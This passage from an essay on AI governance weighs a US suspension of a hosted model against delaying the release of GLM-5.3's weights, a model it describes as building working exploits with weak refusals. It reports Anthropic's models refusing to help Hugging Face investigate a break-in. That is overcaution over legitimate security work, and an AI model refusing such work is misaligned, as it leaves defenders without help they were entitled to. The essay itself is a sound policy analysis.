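Anthropic gains if free competitors face restrictions. Investors valued it at about $2 trillion when it listed on the stock market in November (Matthews, 2026, *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*). OpenAI has a similar interest. Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with advanced hacking skills.

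Companies on the other side have just as much at stake. KrASIA reports that Z.ai's shares rose more than 2,000% between January and late June, as GLM-5.2 attracted attention. Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models and to companies that host them. Microsoft, which signed the industry letter, rents out computers on which open models run. Buytaert co-founded Acquia, a company built around Drupal. MacCarthy teaches at Georgetown University and has no obvious product to sell.

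None of this makes an argument wrong, but it is a reason to rely more on evidence that a rival or neutral tester has checked, such as CAISI's results for GLM-5.3, and less on anyone's account of why their own business model is safest.

### Who controls the controllers

Strong control concentrates power by letting a few people decide who may use a model. They usually keep it for themselves, as Anthropic did when it limited Fable 5's help with AI research for everyone else. They then have an ability that others lack and can refuse it to a competitor, a critic or a foreign hospital. They may be mistaken about what protects the public, or may not be trying to protect it. Outsiders who can neither inspect the model nor get another one as good can't easily find this out, and can do little about it if they do. Strong central control therefore protects the public only if the people who hold it are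 accountable.

Stronger control over released models makes it harder for criminals to get around restrictions, but it can also leave people without an alternative when the controller treats them badly. When Anthropic's models refused to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. If nobody had been allowed to publish such a model, Hugging Face would have had to accept the refusal.

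Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over mass surveillance shows that private control has the same problem. Many Americans may be glad that the company's executives refused, but the public had no say in the decision, and other executives could decide differently.

Governments have misjudged the danger of a technology before. Kapoor and Narayanan describe how the United States restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Officials feared that encryption would help criminals hide. Court rulings and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The courts could correct the mistake because programmers could challenge the rules in public.

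Publishing a model doesn't make its users accountable, though. Someone who runs an altered copy at home answers to nobody unless the police get involved. Publishing also benefits a company with thousands of chips more than it benefits a student with a laptop. If a model could help one person start an epidemic, keeping it under a poorly supervised ministry's control might be less dangerous than publishing it. The argument supports supervising whoever controls such a model, but not leaving it uncontrolled.

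Supervision has to be specific to be of much use. Whoever blocks or restricts a model should give written reasons, let an independent body repeat the tests, and hear appeals within a fixed time. The restriction should end automatically unless someone justifies it again. Foreign users, such as a virologist in Kenya who loses access to a model, also need a way to appeal. They currently have almost no one to complain to, and they can't vote out an American government or rely on its courts.

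### The June suspension and GLM-5.3

The American government stopped a hosted model that other models could largely replace, while Z.ai published one that attackers could not easily have got elsewhere. For Z.ai's model, the control to judge is a longer delay before publication.

| Question | Suspending Fable 5 | Delaying GLM-5.3's weights for longer |
|---|---|---|
| Does it prevent a serious harm? | Probably not, though officials couldn't be sure at first | Probably, because the model builds working exploits and its refusals are weak |
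| Does it work when similar models exist? | No, other public models found the same flaws | Yes, until another developer publishes a similar model |
| Would something milder do? | Yes, sending security requests to an older model | Perhaps, fixing the most important software first and then publishing |
| Who bears the cost? | Everyone who used Fable 5 | Defenders and researchers who need their own copy |
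| Who checks the controller? | Nobody outside government had a clear role | Nobody outside Z.ai |

The suspension fails on nearly every question. Alternatives were also becoming cheaper during it. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, published the day after the order, rivalled Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at carrying out tasks for roughly half the cost. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) adds that researchers could already find, without such a model, many of the flaws that Mythos was finding. The order also had all three features that Kapoor and Narayanan think require stronger justification. It responded to a harm nobody had demonstrated, it affected people who had done nothing wrong, and officials issued it without a public process.

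Reasonable people can still disagree about the first weekend. Someone who fears a catastrophic attack more than a few days of disruption could defend a two- or three-day suspension while officials checked the evidence, but someone more concerned about the people cut off would have started by rerouting security requests. An 18-day suspension is much harder to defend on either view.

Whether to delay GLM-5.3 is harder to judge. Delaying its release by three more months would have let defenders fix about 65% of the flaws still open if they halved them every two months, but only about 22% at the rough pace of Glasswing's open-source repairs. If another developer had published a similar model after one month, the delay would have let them fix only about 8% at that slower pace. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger if one thinks Z.ai was many months ahead of other open-weight developers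 than if one expects a competitor to publish within weeks.

They may also disagree about who was waiting for the model to be released for download. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders as well as attackers. A hospital in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve might have had no other way to get a model this good at finding security flaws. But during the delay it could have used GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's hosted service, unless its records had to stay in the building. It could also have downloaded GLM-5.2, which was already available.

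On balance, Z.ai should have waited longer than two weeks and published a list of software to repair first, along with a date by which it would either release the weights or explain why not. An indefinite delay would be harder to justify, because the benefit of waiting shrinks as other models catch up, while the harm to defenders continues. Even a limited delay would have achieved little without people to do the repairs.
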